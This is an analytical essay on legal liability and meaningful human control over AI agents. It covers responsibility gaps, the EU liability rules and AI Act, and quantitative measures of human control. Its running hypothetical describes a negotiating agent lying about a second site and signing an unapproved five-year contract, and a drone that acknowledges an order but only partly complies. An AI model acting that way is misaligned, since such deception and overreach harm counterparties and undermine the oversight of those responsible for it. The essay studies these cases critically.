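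Supporters of developer liability can reply that developers should plan for the ordinary ways people use their products. Under the Directive, courts must consider foreseeable use, including foreseeable lapses of concentration, and warnings alone don't make an unsafe product safe. Plenty of customers will switch off a request that keeps interrupting them. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a June 2026 case in which a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users could check the answers themselves. But Google both built and ran that system, so the case does little to show whether a developer or an operator should be liable when they are different parties.

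The reply is more convincing about the lie than about the five-year term. Inventing a second site is wrong in any firm's negotiations, and developers are much better placed than customers to train an agent not to do it. A five-year term might suit a firm with growing sales, and the owner knew best whether it suited this one. It seems reasonable for developers to answer mainly for behaviour that would be bad anywhere, and for operators to answer mainly when an agent suits their business poorly. But the agent had the old one-year contract in its files, so the builder could at least have made it ask before signing for five times as long.

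### Models that leave their developer's hands

Much of the argument for developer liability depends on the developer still being able to control the agent after release. Developers often lack that control over open-weight models, which anyone can download. They can't monitor a downloaded copy, shut it down or force it to update, and users can retrain it to remove its safeguards.

The Directive moves some of the liability to those who build on or modify a developer's work. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then markets it or puts it into service, also counts as a manufacturer. A firm that built its own packaging agent from a free model and used it in its business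 could be both operator and manufacturer.

A developer that releases an open-weight model commercially could still fairly be held responsible for defects that existed on the day of release, because it had full control then and chose to give up the power to correct them later. Holding it responsible for a dangerous ability that a third party added a year afterwards would be much harder to justify.

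### Terms of service

Developers usually write the contracts under which operators use their agents, so they can try to pass the risk on. An earlier version of Cheong and colleagues' paper, *Agents Aren't Agents*, lists compulsory arbitration, class-action waivers and liability caps among the terms providers often use to limit what users can recover. Banks are protecting themselves as well. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan Chase warned in October 2026 that customers who give an agent their login details will bear the losses.

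Terms like these generally don't bind people who never agreed to them, such as the packaging supplier. The Directive also protects injured users who did agree, because no contract can limit what a manufacturer owes an injured person. But it leaves businesses largely free to decide who ultimately pays. After paying the sales manager €600, the builder might recover the money from the packaging firm through an indemnity clause, unless national law on unfair terms prevented it. Legislators who want developers to bear the cost of defects would therefore have to restrict these clauses too.

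## The view that someone must keep enough control to be responsible

The first three views differ on who should be held liable when an agent does harm, but each assumes that a suitable person or company exists. Supporters of the fourth view worry that there may be none. If neither the operator nor the developer could have foreseen or stopped what an agent did, it may be unfair to blame either of them, and blaming the agent is pointless. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. To prevent such gaps before any harm occurs, supporters want to require that some person always keep enough control over an agent to be responsible for what it does.

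### Machines that learn on the job

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, gave the problem its name in 2004. With ordinary machines, Matthias argues, the instructions tell users what to expect, and so pass control from the maker to the user. Somebody who burns down their house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, its manufacturer is responsible, because no user could have expected that. Machines that keep learning while they work upset this division:

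1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if that person had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been free to choose between different actions.
2. A machine that learns as it works changes the rules it follows, so its maker can't predict or check what it will do in a particular situation.
3. Its operator often can't supervise it either, because the machine has better information or acts too fast.
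4. Some of the harm such machines do is therefore outside everybody's control.
5. So it would be unfair to hold anybody responsible for that harm.

Matthias adds that society won't give these machines up, so it will have to deal with the gap. One example is a group of lifts that learns from the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lifts had adjusted their own settings, and a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. The packaging agent's builder could make a similar argument about the lie that cost the supplier £20,000.

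The second premise needs adjusting for today's agents because an agent's language model usually stays fixed while the agent works for a customer. But the model's developers still can't tell from its weights what it will do in every negotiation.

The third premise is more doubtful. Matthias treats control mainly as the ability to predict and supervise a machine, but people can also limit things they can't predict. A farmer who can't predict where a bull will walk can still fence it in. The packaging owner could have capped the signing account without knowing how the agent bargains. In a footnote, Matthias allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising their dangers. This concession matters because most harm by agents follows somebody's decision to sell or use one.

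### Sparrow's killer robots

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, makes a similar argument about weapons that choose their own targets. Sparrow imagines an aircraft run by AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, perhaps because guarding them would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would be a war criminal. Sparrow considers who could stand trial instead:

- **The programmers** may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. If it learns from experience, blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
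- **The commanding officer** sent the weapon into battle but didn't choose the target. The more the weapon really decides for itself, the less fair it is to blame the officer.
- **The machine** can't suffer, so nobody can really punish it.

Sparrow believes that a just war requires somebody to be responsible for each death, partly because grieving relatives deserve to know who made the decision and why. He therefore thinks it would be wrong to use weapons that leave nobody responsible for the deaths they cause. Requiring a human to approve each attack would avoid the problem for a while, but Sparrow expects armies to drop the requirement, because combat is getting too fast for people and enemies can jam the link to the operator.

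Sparrow seems to dismiss the officer's responsibility too quickly. Sparrow accepts that officers who fire long-range artillery are responsible for shells that land off target, because they took that risk. An officer who sends out a weapon whose choices nobody can predict also takes a risk. Sparrow replies that a weapon that chooses its targets is different from one that is merely inaccurate. But the officer knew that the weapon would choose, and so could be guilty of recklessness.

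Still, recklessness is a different wrong from murdering prisoners. Similarly, the packaging owner may have been careless with a signing account without lying. If there is a responsibility gap, it is between blame for deploying the machine and blame for what the machine then did.

Sparrow later took a more cautious position in *Robots and Respect*, concluding that the theoretical case for calling these weapons evil in themselves is weaker than critics have sometimes claimed but still strong enough to support a ban.

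### The moral crumple zone

A company can easily put a person next to a machine and call that person responsible. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares people in this position to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A moral crumple zone is a human who takes the blame for an automated system they had limited control over. This protects the technology's reputation and harms the nearest human, whereas a car's crumple zone protects the driver.

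One of Elish's cases is the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. A safety driver was at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. Two months later, investigators reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian. The car, a Volvo, had its own automatic braking, which would probably have stopped it in time but was disabled whenever Uber's software was driving. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment.

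Prosecutors charged only the driver, who had been looking at a phone and was partly to blame. But Uber had designed the set-up, turned off the Volvo's automatic emergency braking, and relied on one person to stay alert while the car drove itself.

An office could create a moral crumple zone just as easily. Suppose the packaging firm switched approvals back on and told its bookkeeper to check 200 of the agent's emails a day on top of their normal work. The bookkeeper would be the obvious person to blame for missing the lie, despite having about as much real influence over the agent as before. A rule that only required a human somewhere in the process would put many people in this position.

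### Tracking and tracing

Supporters of the fourth view therefore ask for *meaningful* human control, which is enough control to make it fair to hold a person responsible. According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), the campaign group Article 36 introduced the term in a 2013 report on British weapons, and within a year it was a central theme of UN talks. The term still has no generally accepted definition.

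The most influential attempt comes from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They start from a theory that people are responsible for their actions only when they act through a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is truly their own. This rules out actions caused by phobias or brainwashing, for example. They adapt the theory into two necessary conditions for machines.

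The first condition is tracking, which requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the relevant facts, so that it would have acted differently if these had been different. A system can produce good results without meeting this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It seemed to work well, but it was detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

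The second is tracing, which requires that at least one person who helped to design or use the system understands, or is in a position to understand, its capabilities and possible effects. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may justifiably blame them for those effects. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its weaknesses but think that using it properly is the commanders' job, while the commanders accept that job but overestimate the weapon. Tracing fails here because nobody meets both requirements.

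Neither condition requires a person to approve every action or even to be awake. Designers can make the tracking condition easier to meet by simplifying the system's surroundings. A self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists might still be under meaningful human control if it has a lane to itself.

The packaging agent seems to fail the tracking condition. If the firm had been about to halve its output, the agent would presumably still have ordered 50% more, because it was pursuing a low unit price, much as the software was detecting snow. The agent also failed the condition when it invented a second site, because the supplier's interest in honest dealing was also a relevant reason.

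Tracing is harder to judge. The owner surely knew that other people would hold the firm to contracts signed in its name. Whether the owner was in a position to understand that the agent could sign a five-year contract depends partly on what the builder told them when they switched off approvals. The builder understood what the agent could do, but may have assumed that customers would be responsible for how they used it.

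| Version of the deal | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|
| The owner turned off approvals using a setting labelled "Stop asking me" | Fails | Doubtful, since the builder understood the risk but the owner expected the blame |
| The owner turned off approvals after a clear warning | Fails | Met by the owner |
| The owner slept, but had set a one-year limit and a £45,000 cap | Mostly met for the contract, but not for the lie | Met by the owner |
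| The owner told the agent to lie, and it did | Met, at least for the owner's reasons | Met by the owner |

In the second row, tracking fails, so the agent is not under meaningful human control, but the owner is still an obvious person to blame. Losing meaningful human control therefore does not always create a responsibility gap, because sometimes it happens when somebody is careless with an agent they understand.

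The last row shows that a system can meet both conditions and still do wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this, giving the example of a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war. But they don't settle whose reasons a system should track. If legal reasons against fraud outrank the owner's wish for a discount, tracking fails in the last row as well. A court would have to settle that before using the test.

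### A legal duty to keep control

The EU's AI Act turns part of this idea into law. Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when it goes wrong, guard against trusting it too much, and override or stop it.

Article 26 requires deployers, who are roughly the operators, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk, and keep any logs they control for at least six months. This partly answers Perez's objection that the Act doesn't specify who may use the stop button, because the deployer has to choose someone and give them the authority. The Act still leaves open exactly when that person should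 press it.

These duties support tracing more than tracking. A trained overseer with a stop button may understand an agent well even while it pursues the wrong goal.

The duties apply only to high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. Screening software like Workday's would generally count as high-risk if employers used it in the EU, but a packaging agent almost certainly wouldn't. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most of these uses. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts and medical devices.

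A deployer that breaches Article 26 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small firms, whichever is lower). The Act doesn't give victims a right to damages, so an injured person would need a claim under other law. They might use the breach as evidence of carelessness.

The AI Act exempts military systems, and international rules on autonomous weapons are at a much earlier stage. The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that 128 states at a UN conference agreed on 21 November 2026 to start drafting an international instrument over the next two years. Nearly 100 countries had wanted to negotiate a legally binding one. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States, Russia and Israel weakened the agreement,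 which leaves open whether any new rules will be legally binding. Even a requirement for meaningful human control would be hard to draft. Liu and Xu note that the United States has criticised the term as subjective and ambiguous.

### Critics who deny that there is a gap

*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects Sparrow's argument and denies that autonomous weapons are wrong in principle. A critic can object that somebody or something is responsible in either case. If a machine really makes its own decisions, it should be responsible for them, and otherwise the decisions belong to the people who designed it and sent it out.

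Sparrow tries to escape this dilemma by comparing intelligent weapons with child soldiers. Children make real choices, so their commanders don't fully control them, but the children are too young to be fully responsible. Sparrow thinks intelligent weapons will be in the same position for the foreseeable future.

The comparison with child soldiers also supports the critics, because the law does blame the adults who use them. In its first conviction, in 2012, the International Criminal Court found the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga guilty of recruiting children under 15 and using them to fight. But a court would need further grounds to convict a commander of the killings those children carried out. Blaming an operator for using an AI agent carelessly likewise fills only part of the responsibility gap, because blaming the operator for the harm the agent did would also need further grounds.

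It doesn't fill the gap at all if everybody was careful. Suppose the packaging owner had set sensible limits and told the agent to be honest, and the builder had tested it in a million negotiations without finding a lie. If the agent then lied to the supplier, nobody would be to blame.

The critics can call this an accident and point out that accidents are nothing new. In Matthias's example, a NASA technician steering a vehicle on Mars by remote control loses it in a hole because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute signal delay. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the cost. The supplier may reply that someone who has been lied to feels wronged, not unlucky. That difference is real, but it seems too small to justify banning the agent over a £20,000 commercial loss.

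Others would fill the gap by assigning someone to answer for the machine. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything done in war. They suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for what autonomous robots do. A general who volunteered would have less reason than Sparrow's officer to complain of unfairness, and a strong reason to refuse weapons they didn't trust.

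Having a volunteer answer for a machine works better for resignations and apologies than for prison sentences, because agreeing to answer for a crime doesn't make someone guilty of it. The volunteer would also need the power to refuse or withdraw the machine, or they would be taking the blame for something they couldn't control.

### Compensation without blame

Some people accept that gaps exist but think the law can handle them by separating compensation from blame. Matthias mentions insurance and taxes as ways to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that strict liability requires only a fairly simple kind of causal control, whereas criminal guilt usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. The packaging firm's insurer could therefore pay the supplier without anyone proving that the owner deserved blame.

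The idea can work even when nobody can find an owner. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, discuss an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. They compare it to a ship. Shipowners are often abroad or hidden behind shell companies, so maritime law lets a claimant sue the ship itself. If the owner doesn't appear, the court can have the ship or its cargo sold to pay the judgment. A court could similarly seize an agent's funds, and neither remedy requires believing that the ship or the agent did anything blameworthy. But this helps only if the agent has funds that the court can reach, and while a ship is worth something itself, an agent's account might hold too little to cover the harm.

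Compensation probably gives the packaging supplier most of what it wants, but it does much less for Sparrow's grieving relatives, who want to know who decided that somebody should die. The case for requiring meaningful human control is therefore strongest when an agent could kill people or do other harm that money can't repair. For ordinary contracts, insurance may close most of the responsibility gap more cheaply.

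### Liability for failing to keep control

If people have a duty to keep control, failing to keep it might make them liable even if they could no longer prevent the harm when it occurred. The standard example is drunk drivers, who may be unable to drive safely when they crash but are responsible because they chose to drink, knowing that they would drive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add the case of a pilot who is "locked in" to a cockpit system that prevents them from avoiding a collision. A pilot who could have checked the system before the flight, but didn't, may be responsible for the crash. If the pilot did everything reasonable and the designers misunderstood their own system, the designers are responsible instead. Designers also have a duty not to make such checks too difficult.

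These examples depend on an earlier choice that was free and reasonably well informed, so the wording of the packaging product's settings menu matters here too.

The missing control should usually also have been able to prevent the harm. At the approval step, the owner would probably have recognised both the five-year term and the invented second site as mistakes and stopped them. Approval would not have stopped a hidden fault that swapped the contract afterwards. If the owner had switched approvals off and that fault had then caused the loss, making the owner pay because approvals were off would punish them for something that made no difference.

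Regulators don't need that link. The EU's fines for deployers that never appoint an overseer can apply before anybody is hurt, as can Britain's ban on unsupervised driverless cars.

Some proposals would also loosen the link between control and responsibility for compensation. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) suggests a treaty rule for states that use cyber weapons able to choose their own targets. The state would be responsible for harm the weapon did within the limits of its authorisation, even if no human chose the target. To avoid responsibility, the state would have to prove both that its control over the weapon met a set standard and that the harm came from something outside the weapon's programmed limits.

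Under a similar rule for businesses, the packaging firm would lose as soon as the supplier showed that the agent had lied and caused the loss. The firm would struggle to prove that it had kept enough control, because it had switched off approvals and the agent's programmed limits did not rule out lying. The supplier would not have to prove that the approval step would have caught the lie. Such a rule seems fair for a state that attacks a hospital's computers, but harsh on a firm of twelve people. A milder version could still presume that the missing control would have prevented the harm, but let the firm use its logs to prove otherwise.

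## Can an operator's control be measured?

A rule that makes operators prove they kept enough control works only if someone can determine how much control they had. A sliding scale of liability requires more than that, because a court must also work out each party's share. The European Parliament's 2020 draft gave no method for doing so.

Engineers and computer scientists have proposed several ways to quantify human control. None produces a percentage that a court could convert directly into damages, but some would help answer narrower questions, such as whether an approver was really deciding anything or whether anyone could have stopped the agent in time.

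A court normally has to judge a particular act, so it matters whether a measure of control describes that act or the operator's general habits. An owner who is careful on most nights may be careless on the night in question. The court must also be able to calculate the measure from the records it is likely to have.

### How much the operator's decisions add

Suppose the packaging firm turns approvals back on. The agent labels each proposed action as routine or risky, and the owner approves or refuses it. If the owner always does what the label suggests, anyone who knows the label already knows the decision, and the owner adds nothing. Douer and Meyer (2018) turned this idea into a score between 0 and 1 in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*.

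The score uses entropy, which measures in bits how uncertain an observer is about something before finding out. If X can take several values, each with probability p(x), its entropy is:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. A yes-or-no event with a 10% chance has an entropy of 0.47 bits, because an observer can usually guess the outcome, and a certain event has an entropy of 0. Conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is the average uncertainty about X that remains after the observer learns Y. It equals H(X,Y) − H(Y), where H(X,Y) is the entropy of X and Y together.

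If X is the operator's decision and Y is the system's label, the ResQu score is:

Resp(X) = H(X|Y) / H(X)

This is the fraction of the uncertainty about the operator's decision that the label doesn't remove. Suppose the agent marks 10% of its actions as risky, and the owner refuses 3% of the routine actions and 50% of the risky ones. Out of 1,000 actions, the owner refuses 27 routine and 50 risky ones, or 7.7% of the total. The calculation goes as follows:

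1. The entropy of the owner's decisions, H(X), is 0.392 bits.
2. The entropy of the agent's labels, H(Y), is 0.469 bits.
3. The joint entropy, H(X,Y), is 0.744 bits.
4. The uncertainty left once the label is known is 0.744 − 0.469 = 0.275 bits.
5. The score is 0.275 / 0.392, or about 0.70.

Other owners who use the same agent get very different scores:

| How the owner decides | ResQu score |
|---|---|
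| Refuses 3% of routine actions and 50% of risky ones | 0.70 |
| Refuses no routine actions and 95% of risky ones | 0.06 |
| Approves everything | None, because the formula divides 0 by 0 |
| Tosses a coin each time | 1 |
| Refuses one action in 1,000, picked at random | 1 |
| Refuses every routine action and approves every risky one | 0 |

The score distinguishes the owners in the first two rows, which a count of clicks would not do, because both reviewed the same 1,000 actions. The first owner often disagrees with the label, presumably because of something the agent doesn't know, while the second mostly follows the agent's advice.

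The other rows show that the score has little to do with good judgement. An owner who decides by tossing a coin gets a perfect score, because no label can predict the result. An owner who approves everything has no score, but can get a perfect one by refusing one action in every thousand, chosen at random. The score also gives a £5 order for envelopes the same weight as a £282,000 contract.

ResQu can also attribute the operator's work to the machine. If the owner had told the agent to label every contract over £45,000 as risky, following the label would mean following the owner's rule, yet the owner would score close to 0. ResQu can also overstate the operator's share of the outcomes, because Douer and Meyer assume that the system has no noise of its own and attribute whatever its variables can't explain to the human. A hidden fault that sometimes filed the wrong contract could therefore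 raise the owner's score.

Douer and Meyer's main example is a weapon system that identifies targets and either waits for a human to approve each attack or attacks unless a human objects. They treat the two arrangements alike because the human in their model always makes a decision, and the only difference is whether the human has to act on it. The difference matters a lot for the packaging firm, because if the owner is asleep, the agent will sign the contract unless it has to wait for approval.

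### Testing the score on students

Douer and Meyer also use the model to predict what share a perfectly rational person would have. The prediction depends mostly on how accurate the person is compared with the machine. A rational person who is much less accurate should usually follow the machine, so their share will be low.

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), Douer and Meyer tested these predictions in two laboratory experiments. In the first, 60 students played quality inspectors in a factory. They saw a rectangle on a screen and judged whether it came from a group of mostly longer rectangles, which stood for defective items, or a group of mostly shorter ones. The groups overlapped, so nobody could be right every time. Half the students had an easy version, in which an ideal judge working alone would be right about 87% of the time, and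 half had a hard version, in which the same judge would be right about 69% of the time.

Students accepted or rejected items with the help of a computer, which showed its classification of each item with a red or green light. Each student made 100 decisions with a computer that was right 87% of the time and 100 with one that was right 69% of the time. The researchers treated the first 50 with each computer as practice. Students earned one point for a correct decision, lost one for rejecting a good item, and lost two for accepting a defective one.

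In the second experiment, 30 students did the hard version with two computers that were equally good at telling defective items from good ones. One computer balanced missed defects against false alarms as the students should. The other was set to miss almost no defects, so it raised false alarms on 65% of the good items.

| Student and computer | Predicted score | Measured score |
|---|---|---|
| Weak student, weak computer | 69% | 77% |
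| Weak student, strong computer | 12% | 46% |
| Strong student, weak computer | 87% | 85% |
| Strong student, strong computer | 47% | 60% |
| Weak student, strong computer (second experiment) | 12% | 43% |
| Weak student, strong computer with many false alarms | 73% | 85% |

Across these six conditions, the correlation was 0.98 between predicted and average measured scores, and 0.943 between measured scores and the students' own ratings of their contribution. The students therefore had a fairly good sense of when their contribution mattered, although their ratings depended more on how good they thought the computer was than on how much they had contributed.

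The exception is the weak students with a strong computer, whose measured scores were more than three times the prediction in both experiments. A correlation can still be very high, because it measures whether the two sets of numbers rise and fall together, not whether they match. These students overrated their own ability and overruled the computer too often. In the first experiment, they would have done better if they had ignored the rectangles and copied the light.

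The students raised their scores by making worse decisions, which makes it hard to treat a high score as a sign of good control. This is less of a problem for a sliding scale of liability, because a person who overrules a better machine has more influence on the result, and it seems fair that they should answer for more of it. But a court would have to use the measured score rather than the predicted one, which would have assigned these students 12% when their real share was over 40%.

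The experiments also made judging easier than it is in most offices, because the students learned after every decision whether they had been right. An owner who approves an agent's email may never find out. Most of the students were studying engineering, and nobody's job or savings depended on their decisions about the rectangles.

### From the average to the accident

ResQu describes an average over many decisions. It assumes that neither the human's behavior nor the machine's changes much across those decisions, so the figure can be misleading if the agent is updated or the operator gets tired. Douer and Meyer suggest limiting the calculation to stable periods.

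*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) shows what can go wrong when people apply an average to an accident. In the cheese factory it studied in Israel, an alarm tells the control-room operator when one of 30 milk tanks is empty. The operator then presses a button that flushes the tank with detergent. About once a month, a sensor fails and the alarm goes off for a tank that still contains milk.

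The alarm is right 99.975% of the time. Even when an operator suspects a false alarm, the chance that it is one is only about 0.2%. Flushing a full tank costs about 5,040 shekels, while climbing up to check a tank that turns out to be empty costs about 750 in lost production. Obeying the alarm despite the suspicion would therefore cost about 11 shekels on average, compared with almost 750 for checking. The best policy is always to obey, so the operator's ResQu score is 0.

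The researchers asked five people at the factory about an imagined accident in which an operator obeyed a false alarm and ruined 2,000 litres of milk. The factory's control-room operator thought the imagined operator had mostly acted correctly. The shift supervisor, the quality manager and the finance chief held the imagined operator fully responsible.

Douer and colleagues compare the managers' reaction to the common tendency to blame people for what their circumstances made them do. That is probably right about most alarms, but the score of 0 doesn't settle whether the operator in the imagined accident was careless that morning. The calculation compared obeying only with making a 15-minute climb. The supervisor, who had filled that same tank half an hour earlier and was only away from the control room, thought the operator should have called, which would have taken much less time than climbing.

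In a later paper, *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) accept that nobody can calculate the average for a single event, because one decision doesn't reveal the probabilities behind it. For single events, they offer one score for the person's share of the information behind the decision and another for how reasonable the decision was, given everything the person knew.

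Their example is a warning system that looks for a problem present in 20% of cases. The system raises a warning, which by itself would put the chance of a problem at 72%. The operator's own observation would by itself put it at 1%. An ideal reasoner who combined the two would arrive at 8%. That is much closer to the operator's figure than to the system's, so the operator's share of the information is 79%. The operator dismisses the warning, but there was a problem.

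The second score compares the expected value of the operator's choice with that of the best available choice. Missing a problem is twice as bad as a false alarm, but with only an 8% chance of a problem, dismissing the warning was still the best choice. The operator therefore gets a perfect 1 for reasonableness despite the bad result. Keeping the scores separate helps lawyers because someone can supply most of the information behind a harmful decision without being at fault.

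Reasonableness is the harder measure to use. The formula is e^(U − U\*), where U is the expected value of the chosen action and U\* that of the best one. The score depends on the unit of value. An option worth £1 less than the best one scores 0.37 if the court counts in pounds, practically 0 if it counts in pence, and 0.999 if it counts in thousands of pounds. Douer and Meyer note that most of their scores are close to 0 or 1, so in practice the formula sorts choices into reasonable and unreasonable, which judges already do without it.

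If the owner of the packaging firm had seen the email about a second site, both scores would have been easy to estimate. The owner knew there was no second site, so nearly all the relevant information was the owner's, and approving the email would have been plainly unreasonable. However, the owner never saw it. A court could score the earlier decision to switch approvals off, but it would need the probabilities the owner should have had in mind months before, which no log contains.

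The average requires less guesswork. When approvals are on, a log of each label and decision is enough to calculate it. The result could show that an employee the firm calls its safeguard was only passing on the agent's recommendations. When approvals are off, the log contains no decisions to measure.

### What would have had to be different

Counterfactual measures assess a particular harmful act rather than an operator's habits. They compare what happened with what would have happened if somebody had decided otherwise. The best known comes from *Responsibility and Blame*, in which the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern define a person's degree of responsibility for an outcome as 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change to make that person's choice decisive. Somebody who didn't contribute to the outcome gets 0.

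In an election won by 6 votes to 5, every winning vote is decisive, so N is 0 and each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1. If the result is 11–0, five other people would have to switch sides before one voter could change the outcome, so N is 5 and each voter has a degree of 1/6.

Suppose the packaging firm sends the agent's contracts to its bookkeeper and then to its owner, and both approve the five-year deal. If the firm requires both approvals, either person could have stopped the contract by refusing, so N is 0 for both and each has a degree of 1. If one approval is enough and the firm counts them together, neither person could have stopped the contract unless the other also refused, so N is 1 for both and each has a degree of 1/2.

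These degrees can't be read as shares of a loss, because they don't have to add up to 1. Under the first rule they add up to 2, and the eleven voters' degrees add up to 11/6. A court could scale the two degrees of 1 down to 50% each, but it would then have to include everyone else whose choice was decisive. The builder could have trained the agent differently and the supplier could have asked for a longer look at the figures, so each might also have a degree of 1.

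The formula can also give people the same degree when their power differs. Suppose a contract goes through if the owner approves it, or if the bookkeeper and the buyer both do, and all three approve. The owner could have blocked it with either colleague, but the bookkeeper and the buyer could not have blocked it without the owner. All three still have a degree of 1/2, because each needed one other person to refuse too.

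*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) criticises the measure for ignoring this and proposes using the Shapley value, a standard way to divide credit within a group. Each person's value is the fraction of all possible orderings in which adding that person completes a group able to change the outcome. Here the owner gets 2/3 and each of the others gets 1/6. These figures add up to 1, so they would at least work as shares.

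Neither method takes account of how carefully anyone decided. If refusing would have stopped the email with the lie, an owner who read it closely and missed the lie, one who tossed a coin, and one who approves everything all have a degree of 1. ResQu gave those three owners completely different results. The counterfactual measure comes closer to capturing the capacity to control, since it depends on what a refusal would have achieved, while ResQu comes closer to capturing exercised control.

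Chockler and Halpern use a separate measure, the degree of blame, to account for what a person knew. It is the person's average degree of responsibility across the situations they thought possible beforehand, weighted by how likely each seemed. If ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one rifle has a live bullet, the marksman who fired it has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the rest have 0. If none of them knows who has the live bullet, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

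A doctor who doesn't know about a drug's side effects has no blame by this measure, but Chockler and Halpern point out that a court may instead consider what the doctor should have known. Similarly, if the packaging owner should have known that the agent lies in one negotiation out of 2,000, and the approval step would always have caught the lie, the owner's degree of blame for switching approvals off is 1/2,000. This is a sensible estimate of the risk the owner took on one deal, but once the lie has happened, it would be absurd to use it as the owner's share of the £20,000 loss.

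The results also depend on how an expert sets up the problem. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits it first. If she had not thrown, Billy's would have broken it. In Chockler and Halpern's more detailed model, Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1 if the analyst allows a scenario in which Billy throws and misses, and 1/2 if the analyst rules that out because Billy never misses. Two expert witnesses could agree on every fact about an agent and still give a court figures that differ by a factor of two.

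Still, courts already ask the basic question. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, compares the underlying definition of causation with the NESS test from legal scholarship, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the harm. The measure also seems to match the way people allocate responsibility, at least qualitatively (Chockler, 2016, *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*).

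With two or three approvers, a judge could do the calculation by hand. Chockler and Halpern prove that it is very hard in general, which could matter if hundreds of agents contributed to one outcome. For most claims, the evidence will be a bigger problem than the arithmetic. A log can show that the owner never saw the email, but somebody still has to decide whether the owner would have read it properly.

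Douer and Meyer rejected this measure for their own purposes because it starts from a known set of actions and a known outcome, whereas designers need to predict how much a human will contribute across many uncertain situations. A court examines past actions and their outcome, so the measure may suit courts.

### Scores that combine several kinds of control

Other researchers score several aspects of control and combine them. The most detailed recent scheme is the Control Quality Score, which Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, designed for military AI agents. It is meant to run continuously during a mission and has six parts, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

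| Part | What it measures | Alert below |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | How closely the agent's reading of instructions matches what the operator meant | 0.7 |
| Correction | How much the agent's behaviour changes after a correction, compared with how much it should | 0.6 |
| Beliefs | How far the agent's confidence in key judgements is from the operator's, at the worst point | 0.6 |
| Irreversible actions | How much is left of a budget for actions that nobody can undo | 0.3 |
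| Freshness | How recently the operator and the agent compared notes | 0.5 |
| Group coherence | The fraction of agents in a group that respond and behave consistently | 0.7 |

The overall score is the lowest of the six. Above 0.8, the mission continues normally. Between 0.6 and 0.8, the operator checks more often, and between 0.4 and 0.6, the agents may take only reversible actions. Between 0.2 and 0.4, they need explicit permission for each action, and below 0.2, they stop acting on their own. Software outside the agents enforces these limits, so that an agent's own reasoning can't override them.

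Sahoo illustrates the score with an imagined mission in which eight drones watch a river crossing. The score starts at 0.92. After 23 minutes, an enemy feeds the drones false sensor data, three of them come to believe in a target that isn't there, and the score drops to 0.64. The commander orders them to disregard the target. One drone acknowledges the order but moves only 40% of its sensor time away from the target. The score falls to 0.58, and the limit on irreversible actions comes into force. The commander then resets that drone's beliefs, and by minute 45 the score has risen to 0.86.

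The last step isn't quite right. The budget for irreversible actions had fallen to 0.71 by minute 28, and it can't rise again unless the commander enlarges it, because the agents can't recover what they have used. With a minimum rule, the overall score should have stayed at 0.71 or lower.

The budget itself is a good idea for commercial agents. It would catch a problem that is easy to miss when looking at each step separately, such as an agent conceding another 2% of volume in each of twenty emails. If each concession used a twentieth of the budget, the agent would have to stop and ask after the last one.

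The freshness part of the score would have helped the packaging firm even sooner. Suppose the firm allowed up to four hours between checks, and the owner last looked at 10 p.m. By 2 a.m. freshness and the whole score would both have been 0, so the agent could not have signed anything at 2.14 a.m.

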